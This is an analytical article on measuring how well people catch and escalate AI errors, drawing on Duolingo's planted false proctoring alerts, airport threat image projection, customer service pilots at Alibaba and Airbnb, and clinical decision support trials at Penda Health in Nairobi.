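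Reviewers therefore have to look for independent evidence in the recording. They should accept the alert if they find some and reject it if they don't. The original guidelines told them to look for irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Typing patterns were hardly independent evidence, because the detector had already based its alert on the typing. On 28 March 2025, Duolingo removed them from the list and added the presence of an external resource. It also told reviewers not to uphold an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour.

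Belzak and colleagues ran one study before this change, from 30 January to 13 February, and one after it, from 15 to 31 July. For each study, they randomly chose 170 exam sessions with no copy-typing alert, no misconduct found by reviewers, and no referral to secondary review. The test takers already had their certified scores, and the study didn't affect them. The researchers added a false alert to each session and mixed the sessions into the reviewers' normal work.

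### Half of the false alerts upheld

The right response to a false alert is to reject it, so here the share of false alerts rejected replaces sensitivity, and the share of genuine alerts rejected replaces the false-escalation rate.

| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Provisional *d'* | 1.3 | 1.7 |

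Some of the "false" alerts may have been right by accident, because the detector and the reviewers both miss some copying. If 5% of test takers copied, the detector would miss 59% of them, so about 3% of the unflagged sessions would involve copying, even if reviewers caught none of it. That would be about five sessions in 170, far fewer than the roughly 85 alerts that reviewers upheld under the original guidelines.

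Duolingo's reviewers consistently scored above 90% on its accuracy checks, according to Ortmann Lee's (2026) conference talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*. But at least one of the company's checks compares reviewers with each other. A calibration tool tells reviewers whether they gave the "consensus answer", the decision most of their colleagues reached, according to the exam's technical manual (Duolingo, 2025). If most reviewers believe a false alert, a reviewer who rejects it is marked wrong. Duolingo's blog also lists automated tools among the reasons reviewers' decisions have become more consistent, and notes that about 90% of reviewers agreed with its plagiarism detector. But reviewers who always obeyed the detector would have agreed with it every time. Planted alerts avoid this problem because the testers already know they are false.

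Real false alarms may be harder to reject than the planted ones. The detector had found almost no sign of copying in the sessions chosen for planted alerts, whereas a real false alarm involves someone whose typing resembles copying. That person may also look more suspicious on video, for instance because they often pause and glance away to think. If so, reviewers would uphold more than half of the real false alarms under the original guidelines.

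### Which genuine alerts were right?

*d'*, calculated with the usual formula, measures how well reviewers told false alerts from genuine ones. Under the original guidelines, *d'* is z(0.50) − z(0.09) = 0 + 1.34, or about 1.3. Under the revised ones, it is z(0.71) − z(0.13) = 0.55 + 1.13, or about 1.7. Reviewers apparently became more willing to reject alerts and somewhat better at choosing which to reject, though a rough calculation puts the gain in *d'* near the limit of what chance could produce.

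Both values are provisional because calculating them properly requires the rate at which reviewers rejected correct alerts. Nobody knew which genuine alerts were correct, and some must have been false alarms. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 9% to 13% could mean that reviewers dismissed more false alarms, overlooked more cheating, or both.

If 10% of the genuine alerts were wrong and reviewers rejected those as often as the planted ones, they would have rejected only about 4% of the correct alerts under the original guidelines (*d'* of about 1.7) and 7% under the revised ones (*d'* of about 2.1). But if real false alarms are harder to recognise than planted ones, the reviewers' *d'* in ordinary work would be lower.

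Whether the new guidelines were an improvement also depends on the share of alerts that are wrong, which is uncertain. If 100 in every 1,000 alerts were wrong, reviewers following the new guidelines would reject 21 more wrong alerts and 19 more correct ones. If 50 in every 1,000 were wrong, they would reject about 10 more wrong alerts and 30 more correct ones. Duolingo would then have to decide whether clearing one honest person is worth letting three cheats through. It might be, since someone falsely accused can lose a university place or a visa.

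The detector's error rates give a rough idea of how many alerts are wrong. If 5% of responses were copied, nearly a third of alerts would be false alarms. Under the original guidelines, reviewers rejected only 9% of the alerts the detector actually raised, so they would have upheld at least 70% of the false alarms. If 20% of responses were copied, about 9% of alerts would be wrong, and the reviewers could have judged every alert correctly. Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of cheating in future studies. For example, Duolingo could pay people to take the exam and copy some of their answers, then check how often reviewers reject the resulting alerts.

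### Chinese and Indian test takers

Reviewers treated the false alerts very differently depending on the test taker's nationality. The Western group in the table consists of American, Canadian and French test takers.

| Test takers | False alerts rejected, original guidelines | False alerts rejected, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% of 25 | 87% of 30 |
| Chinese | 18% of 28 | 71% of 17 |
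| Indian | 40% of 15 | 58% of 19 |

Under the original guidelines, reviewers upheld more than four in five false alerts about Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers shrank from 50 percentage points to 16, while the gap between Indian and Western test takers stayed at just under 30. The paper's abstract links the revised guidelines to more consistent decisions across groups, but this holds only for the Chinese group.

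The groups are small. Only the improvement for Chinese test takers was clearly larger than chance would explain. (The paper's discussion also calls the Western improvement significant, but its results section gives a p-value of 0.104, which is not significant by the usual standard.)

One possible cause is bias. About 70% of the reviewers came from the Americas and Europe, and only 13% from Asia. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), an earlier study of the same exam, found that reviewers were less likely to report violations by people whose nationality was similar to their own.

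Typing habits are another possibility. The largest improvement came after Duolingo told reviewers to stop treating irregular typing as evidence, which would make sense if many Chinese test takers type English in a way that looks odd to reviewers. Niu and colleagues' figures fit this idea, because their detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest test takers from Eastern Asia, 1.5% from Southern Asia and 0.2% from Northern America. Duolingo could separate the two explanations by comparing how Asian and Western reviewers judged the same false alerts.

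The detector wrongly flagged people from Eastern Asia about 12 times as often as people from Northern America, and the reviewers' decisions made the difference larger. Niu and colleagues describe the detector's regional differences as small because it flagged no more than 3% of honest test takers in any major region. If reviewers treated real false alarms like the planted ones, a reviewer following the original guidelines would have wrongly upheld alerts against about 23 in every 1,000 honest test takers from Eastern Asia and fewer than one in 1,000 from Northern America. Under the revised guidelines, the figure for Eastern Asia would fall to about eight. These estimates are rough because the regions and nationalities don't match exactly and some test takers can appeal.

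### Five months between the studies

Ortmann Lee credits the new wording with the rise from 50% to 71%. The published paper is more cautious, because the two studies took place about five months apart and used different sessions. The old recordings couldn't be reused because the exam's appearance had changed and reviewers would have noticed. Duolingo also gives reviewers weekly quizzes on changes in procedure and retrains those whose decisions stand out, so reviewers may have improved for other reasons. The revision made three changes at once, so even if it caused the whole improvement, we can't tell which change mattered.

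Two other explanations look weak. The detector's scores for the two sets of sessions were nearly the same, so the second set was probably not much easier. The second set had fewer Chinese test takers, but that would have raised the overall rejection rate by only about two percentage points.

A fairer comparison would have randomly assigned reviewers to one version of the guidelines or the other over the same period. This needn't have taken more work. With 85 false alerts under each version, a single study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 71%, or slightly less because each reviewer judged several alerts. The main risk is that reviewers would have discussed the new guidelines with each other.

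### No record of who asked for help

At least two reviewers examine each session independently, and they can escalate a difficult session to a senior reviewer or an operations manager. But Belzak and colleagues report only whether reviewers accepted or rejected each alert. They don't mention whether anyone escalated a planted alert, or how they would have counted that.

The choice of sessions also made referral less likely. It excluded any session that had gone to secondary review, which removed the honest test takers whose behaviour had already puzzled someone. A second opinion is most useful in such cases.

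Duolingo's second reviewer may catch some of these mistakes without anyone having to ask. If two reviewers each upheld half of the false alerts and their mistakes were unrelated, both would uphold only a quarter. At the later rate of 29%, both would uphold about 8%. But two people who see the same alert and the same video will often make the same mistake, and in Skitka's flight experiments a second crew member didn't reduce errors. The paper says that only one reviewer judged each genuine alert, so the second reviewer may not consider every alert.

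To test escalation, Duolingo could include some honest but odd-looking sessions that a panel of senior reviewers agreed should be referred to them. It could then calculate *d'* from how often reviewers referred these sessions and how often they referred clear ones.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted errors in live work for much longer. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing a system called threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags at random and records whether the security officer notices. Real bombs are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting errors to a 1964 work by Broadbent, which mentioned earlier suggestions for testing radar operators and industrial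 inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence on what the system measures. It analyses about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. About 2.9% of bags contained a projected image. An officer who suspected a weapon pressed a button and immediately learned whether the system had planted it. If it had, the officer checked the bag again without the image. If it hadn't, the bag went for a further search.

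Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. They split each officer's images into two halves and checked how closely the scores agreed across officers. If a test has a reliability of *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

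*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This formula fitted the airport data well. Officers needed about 100 images each for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. With 200 images, reliability rises to about 0.82. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images, depending on the period.

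Few other workplaces could plant as many errors as Duolingo. If 2% of an adviser's AI answers contained a planted fault, it would take 5,000 answers to include 100 faults, or about a year at 20 answers a day. Duolingo's 170 false alerts per study were shared among its reviewers, so they are enough to assess the group but probably too few to judge individuals.

Officers who noticed more projected weapons were also more likely to notice real ones. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers caught 79% of those hidden in bags. An officer whose score on projected images was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of catching the real item, which would raise the chance from 79% to roughly 85%. The scores therefore help identify the better officers, but they overstate how many weapons an airport would catch, because officers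 noticed a larger share of the projected images than of the real items.

Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Some weapons seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

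Average scores at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, either because officers got better or because they had learned to recognise the images. By the last six months, most officers scored so high that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, about twice as many as at the start. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A company that kept planting the same wrong benefit deadline would have the same problem.

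Like Duolingo's studies, the airport system lacks half the data a tester needs to calculate *d'*. It records missed weapons, but not how often officers wrongly suspect a harmless bag. It counts those stops together with stops for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. Some systems instead project a complete image of a bag, and these can also show harmless bags to measure false alarms.

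Duolingo's reviewers had to dismiss false alerts, whereas airport officers have to find something that no alert has pointed out. The reviewers could therefore make only what Skitka calls commission errors, in this case by accepting a false alert. Duolingo could test for omission errors by removing the alert from sessions with confirmed copying. This matters because its detector misses most copied responses at the 1% setting.

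### Consent, privacy and telling people afterwards

Unlike airport officers, who know the system is testing them but not which bag will contain a weapon, Duolingo's reviewers didn't know there was a test. Belzak and colleagues argue that this captured how people really make decisions, but their paper doesn't mention consent, an ethics review or whether anyone told the reviewers afterwards.

University rules allow research without full consent under certain conditions. Radford University, for example, requires that the research poses no more than minimal risk, doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably be done with full consent. Participants must also get more information afterwards where appropriate. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* adds that the deception shouldn't expose people to risks they would have refused if they had known. A company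 checking its own service may not have to follow such rules, but they are a sensible standard.

Complete secrecy is hard to justify under the third condition, because there is a practical alternative. Some researchers send actors to clinics as "mystery patients" to see how doctors treat them. According to a World Bank blog post, the American Medical Association accepts the deception if researchers seek the doctors' consent. The doctors agree that an actor may come, but they don't know who or when. An employer could ask reviewers to agree once to occasional planted cases over the next year. Knowing about the planted cases might make reviewers more alert for a week or two, but probably not for months if the cases were rare.

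The main risk for staff is to their jobs. Some airports reward or penalise officers based on their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a minimum. That may be reasonable after several hundred images, but it would be unfair to discipline an exam reviewer over three or four false alerts. An employer running a short covert test should promise beforehand to use the results only to assess the group as a whole.

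The people whose sessions are used to test reviewers also need protection. Duolingo's choice of sessions with certified scores was a good safeguard, because a reviewer who upheld a false alert couldn't change anyone's result. But staff still searched recordings of honest people in their homes for signs of cheating, which those people may not have expected after passing the exam. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) commits the company to publishing how it uses test-taker data, and this should include its use in covert tests of reviewers.

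A company should also delete the planted alerts and the resulting decisions from its live records. Otherwise, someone who later appeals or retakes the exam could have a false accusation on file. The decisions could also distort the AI, because Duolingo trains its detector partly on reviewers' judgements. The American Medical Association says fake patients must never delay care for real ones, and planted exam sessions likewise shouldn't delay real test takers' results.

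Telling reviewers afterwards that some alerts were planted is respectful and useful for training, since they can watch the recordings again and see what persuaded them. The European airport did this after its covert tests. But it may also make reviewers suspicious, so that they start rejecting genuine alerts that they think the company planted. If Duolingo had told its reviewers about the first study in February, their suspicion could have raised the rejection rate in July even without new guidelines. The fairest solution would have been to tell them soon after the second study ended. Reviewers can now learn about the planted alerts from the published paper or Ortmann Lee's talk, so Duolingo would find it harder to surprise them again.

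## What pilots in customer service and clinics record

Few organisations plant false alerts in live work as Duolingo did. Most try out an AI system on real customers or patients and log what happens, such as who stepped in, how long the case took and whether the customer or patient came back. These records have the advantage of coming from cases with real stakes, but they rarely show which cases needed a human, so nobody can count the missed escalations.

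### Who takes over a chat at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer service workers supervised an AI agent that chatted with customers directly, while another 345 worked without it. The agent handled only standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats. Its supervisors also kept answering other customers themselves, and workers typically had about three chats open at once.

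A supervised chat could pass from the agent to the worker in three ways. One algorithm looked for requests that the agent couldn't handle, and another looked for signs that the customer was getting frustrated. The worker could also step in unprompted. In all three cases, the same worker finished the chat. This involves the first step of escalation, noticing the problem, but it isn't quite escalation because the person who notices the problem also deals with it.

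Wang and colleagues analysed 11,069 supervised chats. Workers started 1,362 takeovers and the algorithms started 5,833. Nobody took over the other 3,874 chats.

Workers may have noticed more than 19% of the problems, because when an algorithm acted first, it was impossible to tell whether the worker would have stepped in a minute later. Workers may also have watched less closely because they knew the algorithms were monitoring the chats. They had little financial reason to step in, since they were paid the same for a supervised chat whoever finished it. Some of the 1,362 takeovers may also have been unnecessary. Alibaba could learn more by delaying the algorithms' alerts by a minute in a random sample of chats and counting how often workers stepped in before the alert, though some customers would be stuck with the agent for longer.

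To measure the effect on service, Wang and colleagues matched each supervised chat with a similar one handled entirely by a worker in the other group. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches.

| Who started the takeover | Chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for a request beyond the agent | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
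| Algorithm, for a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points, possibly by chance | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The lengths differ from the published percentages because the paper reads changes in the logarithm of chat length as if they were percentages. It gives the last one as a 64.6% reduction.)

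Wang and colleagues conclude that people should step in early. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in the chat, and workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and were less proactive, perhaps because they thought they had already lost the customer. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased against these takeovers. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the topic and the tone of the first message. The supervised chats in the second row all involved customers who became frustrated, while many of the matched customers presumably stayed calm, so ratings would differ even if the takeovers had helped. Randomly delaying alerts would be a fairer test of whether timing matters.

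The last row is the most relevant to missed escalations. These customers came back about as often as those who had dealt with a person, so the agent seems to have solved about as many problems, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. Some may also have wanted a person and never got one. Only about 16% of the chats in this comparison were rated, and a low rating doesn't show whether the customer wanted a person, so someone would have to read a sample of the chats to find out.

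### Three escalation rates from one test

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's customer support assistant. In the old version, a single AI model decided what to do and wrote the reply, so it could mention a human agent without having decided to involve one. In the new version, one model makes the decisions, including whether to bring in a human, and a second model writes the reply. Airbnb randomly assigned 2,674 users to one version or the other. The table shows the results as of 5 March 2026.

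| What Airbnb counted | Old version | New version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that sent users to a human after they asked | 5.60% | 3.08% | −45% |
| Replies that offered to connect users to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% | −74% |
| Actual handoffs to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% | −4% |

Escalation fell by three-quarters, by nearly half or hardly at all, depending on the definition. The first two rows count replies, so a customer who receives three offers of help counts three times. The first row also leaves out cases that safety rules sent to a human automatically, which the third row may include.

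None of the rows counts how often users themselves asked for a person. Suppose a guest who is locked out asks for a human three times, and the assistant twice suggests checking the door code before connecting them. The guest has made three requests, but only one of the assistant's replies sends them to a human. A fall in the first row could therefore mean that fewer guests asked, or that the assistant more often answered their requests without connecting them.

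The test was too small to show that the new version doesn't keep people from human help, although Zhao and colleagues see the steady handoff rate as evidence that it doesn't. If the rate is a share of users, the margin of error on the change is about two percentage points, so handoffs could have fallen by more than a quarter. The total can also stay steady while different people get help. When Airbnb ran both versions on the same past requests, 13% of the offers that the new version dropped concerned check-in or access, and 9% concerned a host who wasn't responding. Some of those guests may have needed a person urgently.

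Zhao and colleagues also report that the new version made the right escalation decision 97.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the old one. But when few cases need a human, a system can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. Human reviewers who read conversations with the new version listed missed escalations among its main errors.

A company can avoid much of this confusion by separately logging requests for a person, offers to transfer the customer, accepted offers and completed handoffs. It should also count each customer's problem once, no matter how many messages it takes.

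### When a supervisor checks every answer

At Citizens Advice, supervisors review everything that Caddy drafts, and about 80% of its early responses needed no revision. This figure measures the quality of the drafts, as judged by supervisors, but not the advisers' judgement, because the record is the same whether or not an adviser would have spotted the faulty drafts.

The difference would matter if an office no longer reviewed every draft, perhaps because it had too few supervisors. About 20 of every 100 drafts would then reach clients without the revisions a supervisor would have made, unless an adviser asked for help. According to *Caddy*, advisers with access to the assistant were twice as likely to report confidence in giving advice. That confidence is reasonable while a supervisor approves each answer. If advisers stayed as confident after the reviews stopped, they might ask for help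 less often than they should.

Universal review does produce a human verdict on every case, which Alibaba and Airbnb lack. Citizens Advice could use these verdicts to test advisers at no risk to clients. For a few weeks, advisers would see each draft while the supervisor was checking it, and would click "I'd use this" or "I'd ask about this" before the verdict arrived. Out of 500 drafts, about 100 would need revision. If advisers clicked "I'd ask about this" for 60 of those and 40 of the other 400, their sensitivity would be 60% and their false-escalation rate 10%.

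Supervisors would have to mark which revisions corrected the advice and which only improved the wording. Advisers might also behave differently than they would unsupervised. Being asked about every draft would make them more alert, but knowing that a supervisor would catch any mistake might make them less careful. Supervisors can also miss mistakes, particularly if they get used to approving four drafts out of five, much as users of coding agents get used to approving commands.

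### Tuning alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients without a doctor. Its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes for possible mistakes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks advice that the officer can choose to open. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can then ignore the advice.

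Sometimes the right response to an alert is to escalate. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. An alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

When too many alerts like this are needless, people start ignoring all of them, which is called alert fatigue. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how Penda tried to prevent it. The AI's written instructions included the thresholds for each colour, so Penda adjusted them mainly by rewording the instructions and adding examples. It made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert. It became more lenient about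 gaps in the patient's history, which had set off too many alerts. Those alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required officers to change their note-taking too much.

The timing of the checks also mattered. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version checks each section when the officer moves on to another. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished section, which could produce another red alert. Penda also added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

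In the first two weeks of use, about 13% of officers' ratings of the AI's responses were negative. This later fell to between 4% and 7%, though officers rated only one response in eight. Some officers still complained of too many prompts.

### What officers did after a red alert

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers from January to April 2025. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

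To see whether officers acted on red alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the AI's last check of at least one section was still red. As a baseline, the AI ran silently for officers without the tool and logged the alerts it would have shown. At first, both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the alerts were changing little.

Officers might have missed the alerts, clicked through them without reading, or read them and disagreed. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, coached officers, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

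A log should record whether an alert appeared on the screen and whether the user acknowledged it. One infant with low oxygen died after the AI issued several red alerts. Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer saw them, because Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgements and the alerts didn't always appear.

Logging alerts without showing them to anyone raises an ethical problem. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the AI had logged red alerts that nobody saw. Every trial withholds something from its control group, but here the system had already produced a warning about this particular patient. A pilot could show the most urgent alerts in both groups and withhold only the rest from the control group.

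The left-in-red rate measures compliance, so officers also score well when they follow the AI's wrong advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from an earlier version of the tool. They found harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

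### Errors behind the green ticks

Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, judge the quality of care from the notes of 5,666 randomly sampled visits, rather than relying on the AI's colours. The doctors didn't know which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

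Because the sample was random, it included visits where the AI flagged no concerns. The table shows how often the doctors found an error for each colour of the AI's last check.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red indicated a higher chance of error for three of the four parts, but for tests the colours didn't indicate the chance of error. The doctors found an error in a third of visits where the AI's last check of the treatment was green. The published confidence intervals imply that roughly three-quarters of all treatment errors were in visits that didn't end in red, so a clinic that reviewed only the red visits would have missed them.

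These error rates depend on who did the rating. Two doctors rated the same notes for about a quarter of the visits. By a rough calculation, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so a single doctor's verdict that a particular visit contained an error is weak evidence. The comparison between the two groups of officers is still fair, because the same pool of doctors rated both without knowing which group each visit came from.

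### The later trial

Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether the tool improved patients' health in a separate trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers worked with or without the tool. Treatment failed within two weeks for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and missed referrals. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain this. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Few pilots could therefore use patients' outcomes to show that better escalation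 had helped patients.

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 42.7% of cases, so the panel must have considered at least half of the partial responses unjustified. A log that records only whether an officer changed something after an alert would therefore overstate how well officers responded.

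The trial also produced a rare figure for escalation in live work. Officers with the tool referred 44 of the 130 young children who qualified to see a nutritionist (34%), and those without it referred 35 of 120 (29%). The difference could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues counted all the children who qualified, not only those referred, so we know that about two-thirds in each group were not referred.

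### Auditing cases that nobody escalated

Organisations without such a clear rule can estimate missed escalations by having an expert review a random sample of the cases that users didn't escalate. Suppose a charity's advisers use 10,000 AI answers. They escalate 600, and supervisors find that 150 of those needed review. An expert then checks a random sample of 400 of the remaining 9,400 answers and finds that six also needed review.

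| | Needed review | Did not need review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Not escalated, in the audit | 6 | 394 | 400 |
| Not escalated, estimated total | 141 | 9,259 | 9,400 |

At the audit's rate of 6 in 400, or 1.5%, about 141 of the 9,400 cases that the advisers did not escalate needed escalation. The advisers therefore escalated 150 of about 291 cases that needed it, a sensitivity of about 52%. They also escalated 450 of about 9,709 cases that did not need it, a false-escalation rate of 4.6%. Before the audit, the charity knew only that a quarter of the escalations were needed.

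The estimate is rough because it is based on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of missed cases runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which means 52 to 305 missed escalations and a sensitivity of 33% to 74%. Even if the expert had found no missed cases, there could have been about 70 among the 9,400.

Even a few mistakes by the expert can distort the estimate. If the expert wrongly flags one sound answer in every 100, about four of the six findings will be false alarms, and the true number of missed escalations will be closer to 50 than to 141. The charity should have a second expert check every flagged answer, which takes little time when there are only six, and some of the answers that the first expert passed, in case the first is too lenient.

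It helps if the experts don't work for the team that runs the tool. Penda's own quality team rated 99 outputs from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. The doctors who reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, a sample of 99 would have only about a three in 10,000 chance of containing no harmful outputs. The two groups probably applied different standards, though the tool may also have changed.

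The experts should see only what the adviser saw. Mixing in some unlabelled escalated cases would show whether the experts judge escalated and non-escalated cases by the same standard.

An audit finds more missed cases if it takes extra answers from groups where problems are likely. Suppose 1,400 of the 9,400 clients came back within a week and 8,000 didn't. The charity audits 200 answers from each group and finds 12 missed escalations among clients who came back and one among those who didn't. To estimate the total, it has to apply each group's rate to that group's size. 6% of 1,400 is 84 and 0.5% of 8,000 is 40, which makes 124. If it pooled the results and applied a rate of 13 in 400 to all clients, it would estimate about 306, more than twice as many. A random sample of 400 would have contained only about five missed cases, so sampling this way gives the charity more examples from which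 to learn why advisers didn't ask.

Airbnb follows up on some flagged conversations, but this can't show how many problems go unflagged. Penda's study came closer to a full audit because the doctors rated a random sample of visits. They could also have judged whether the officer in each visit should have called a senior colleague or referred the patient.

Audits should run every week or so, even if the charity waits several months to calculate the rates. A client who was given the wrong deadline can still meet the real one if the expert finds the mistake in time.

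## What the tests have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main tests. Only the test on a mock intensive care ward included a question about whether users wanted a colleague's help, so the third column gives the closest thing to escalation that each test recorded.

| Users | Setting | What counted as escalating | Reference standard | Share of faulty cases | Did users know about the test? | Main result |
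|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | Simulated inbox of draft replies | Correcting the draft | Planted errors | 4 of 18 | Knew it was a study | Caught about a third of the errors |
| 1,298 members of the public | Written symptoms | Choosing a level of care | Answers that three doctors agreed on | None planted, but the chatbots alone were wrong 35% to 51% of the time | Knew it was a study | Chose the right level about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot |
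| 38 intensive care doctors | Mock ward | Stopping the treatment, or asking for a senior doctor | Planted doses, checked by other doctors | 2 of 6 | Knew it was a study | Stopped 83% of unsafe treatments and asked for help with 57% |
| 36 programmers | Laboratory | Fixing the code | Planted faults | 4 of 6, two of them silent | Knew it was a study | Fixed 39% of silent faults |
| 1,053 paid testers | Coding sessions in a test environment | Refusing a command | Planted command | One per session | Knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% refused |
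| Duolingo's exam reviewers | Live work | Rejecting an alert | Planted false alerts | Not reported (170 planted per study) | No | Rejected 50%, then 71% under new guidelines |
| 302 customer service workers at Alibaba | Live chats | Taking over from the AI | None | Unknown | Not reported | Took over 12% of chats unprompted |
| Clinical officers in Nairobi | Live clinics | Acting on a red alert | The AI's own check, plus doctors' ratings of a sample | Treatment errors in about half of visits | Knew their employer tracked their responses | Left 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% without the tool |

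### Noticing, acting and reaching another person

Only the test with programmers recorded separately whether participants noticed a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each person's checks, so they could distinguish participants who saw evidence of a fault but didn't understand it from those who recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

Most of the other tests recorded an action, such as correcting a draft or refusing a command, so we have to infer from it whether the person noticed a fault. Someone who replaces a wrong deadline with the right one has clearly noticed the fault, but someone who refuses a command may just refuse out of habit. A person who does nothing may have noticed the fault and not acted on it, like the two junior doctors whom the nurse talked out of stopping an unsafe treatment.

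None of the tests followed a user from a doubtful AI answer to a colleague who then corrected it. The intensive care doctors said they would like help, but no senior doctor came. People in the Oxford trial chose an ambulance by clicking on that option. The later trial in Nairobi counted real referrals, but the ones it reported depended on whether a child qualified to see a nutritionist, not on whether anyone doubted the AI.

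This gap matters because the colleague may be wrong too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A test therefore shouldn't count every request for help as a success.

### Why 14% and 83% can't be ranked

The table doesn't show that intensive care doctors are about six times as vigilant as people who use coding agents, because the programmers' results varied almost as much within a single experiment, from 8% on the scheduling task to 75% on the billing task. Dissanayake and colleagues' test would look almost as reassuring as the mock ward if they had planted only faults like the scheduling one, and worse than the test of approval prompts if they had planted only faults like the billing one.

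Expertise also affects how obvious a fault is. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the people judging them prescribed those drugs for a living. A command that a system administrator would immediately refuse may not look unsafe to someone who mostly writes web pages.

People's readiness to say no also matters. Anthropic hasn't published how often its testers refused safe commands. If they refused only one in 200, their *d'* would be about 1.5, the same as that of the doctors deciding whether to stop a treatment. The testers would then be as good as the doctors at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, but far less willing to say no.

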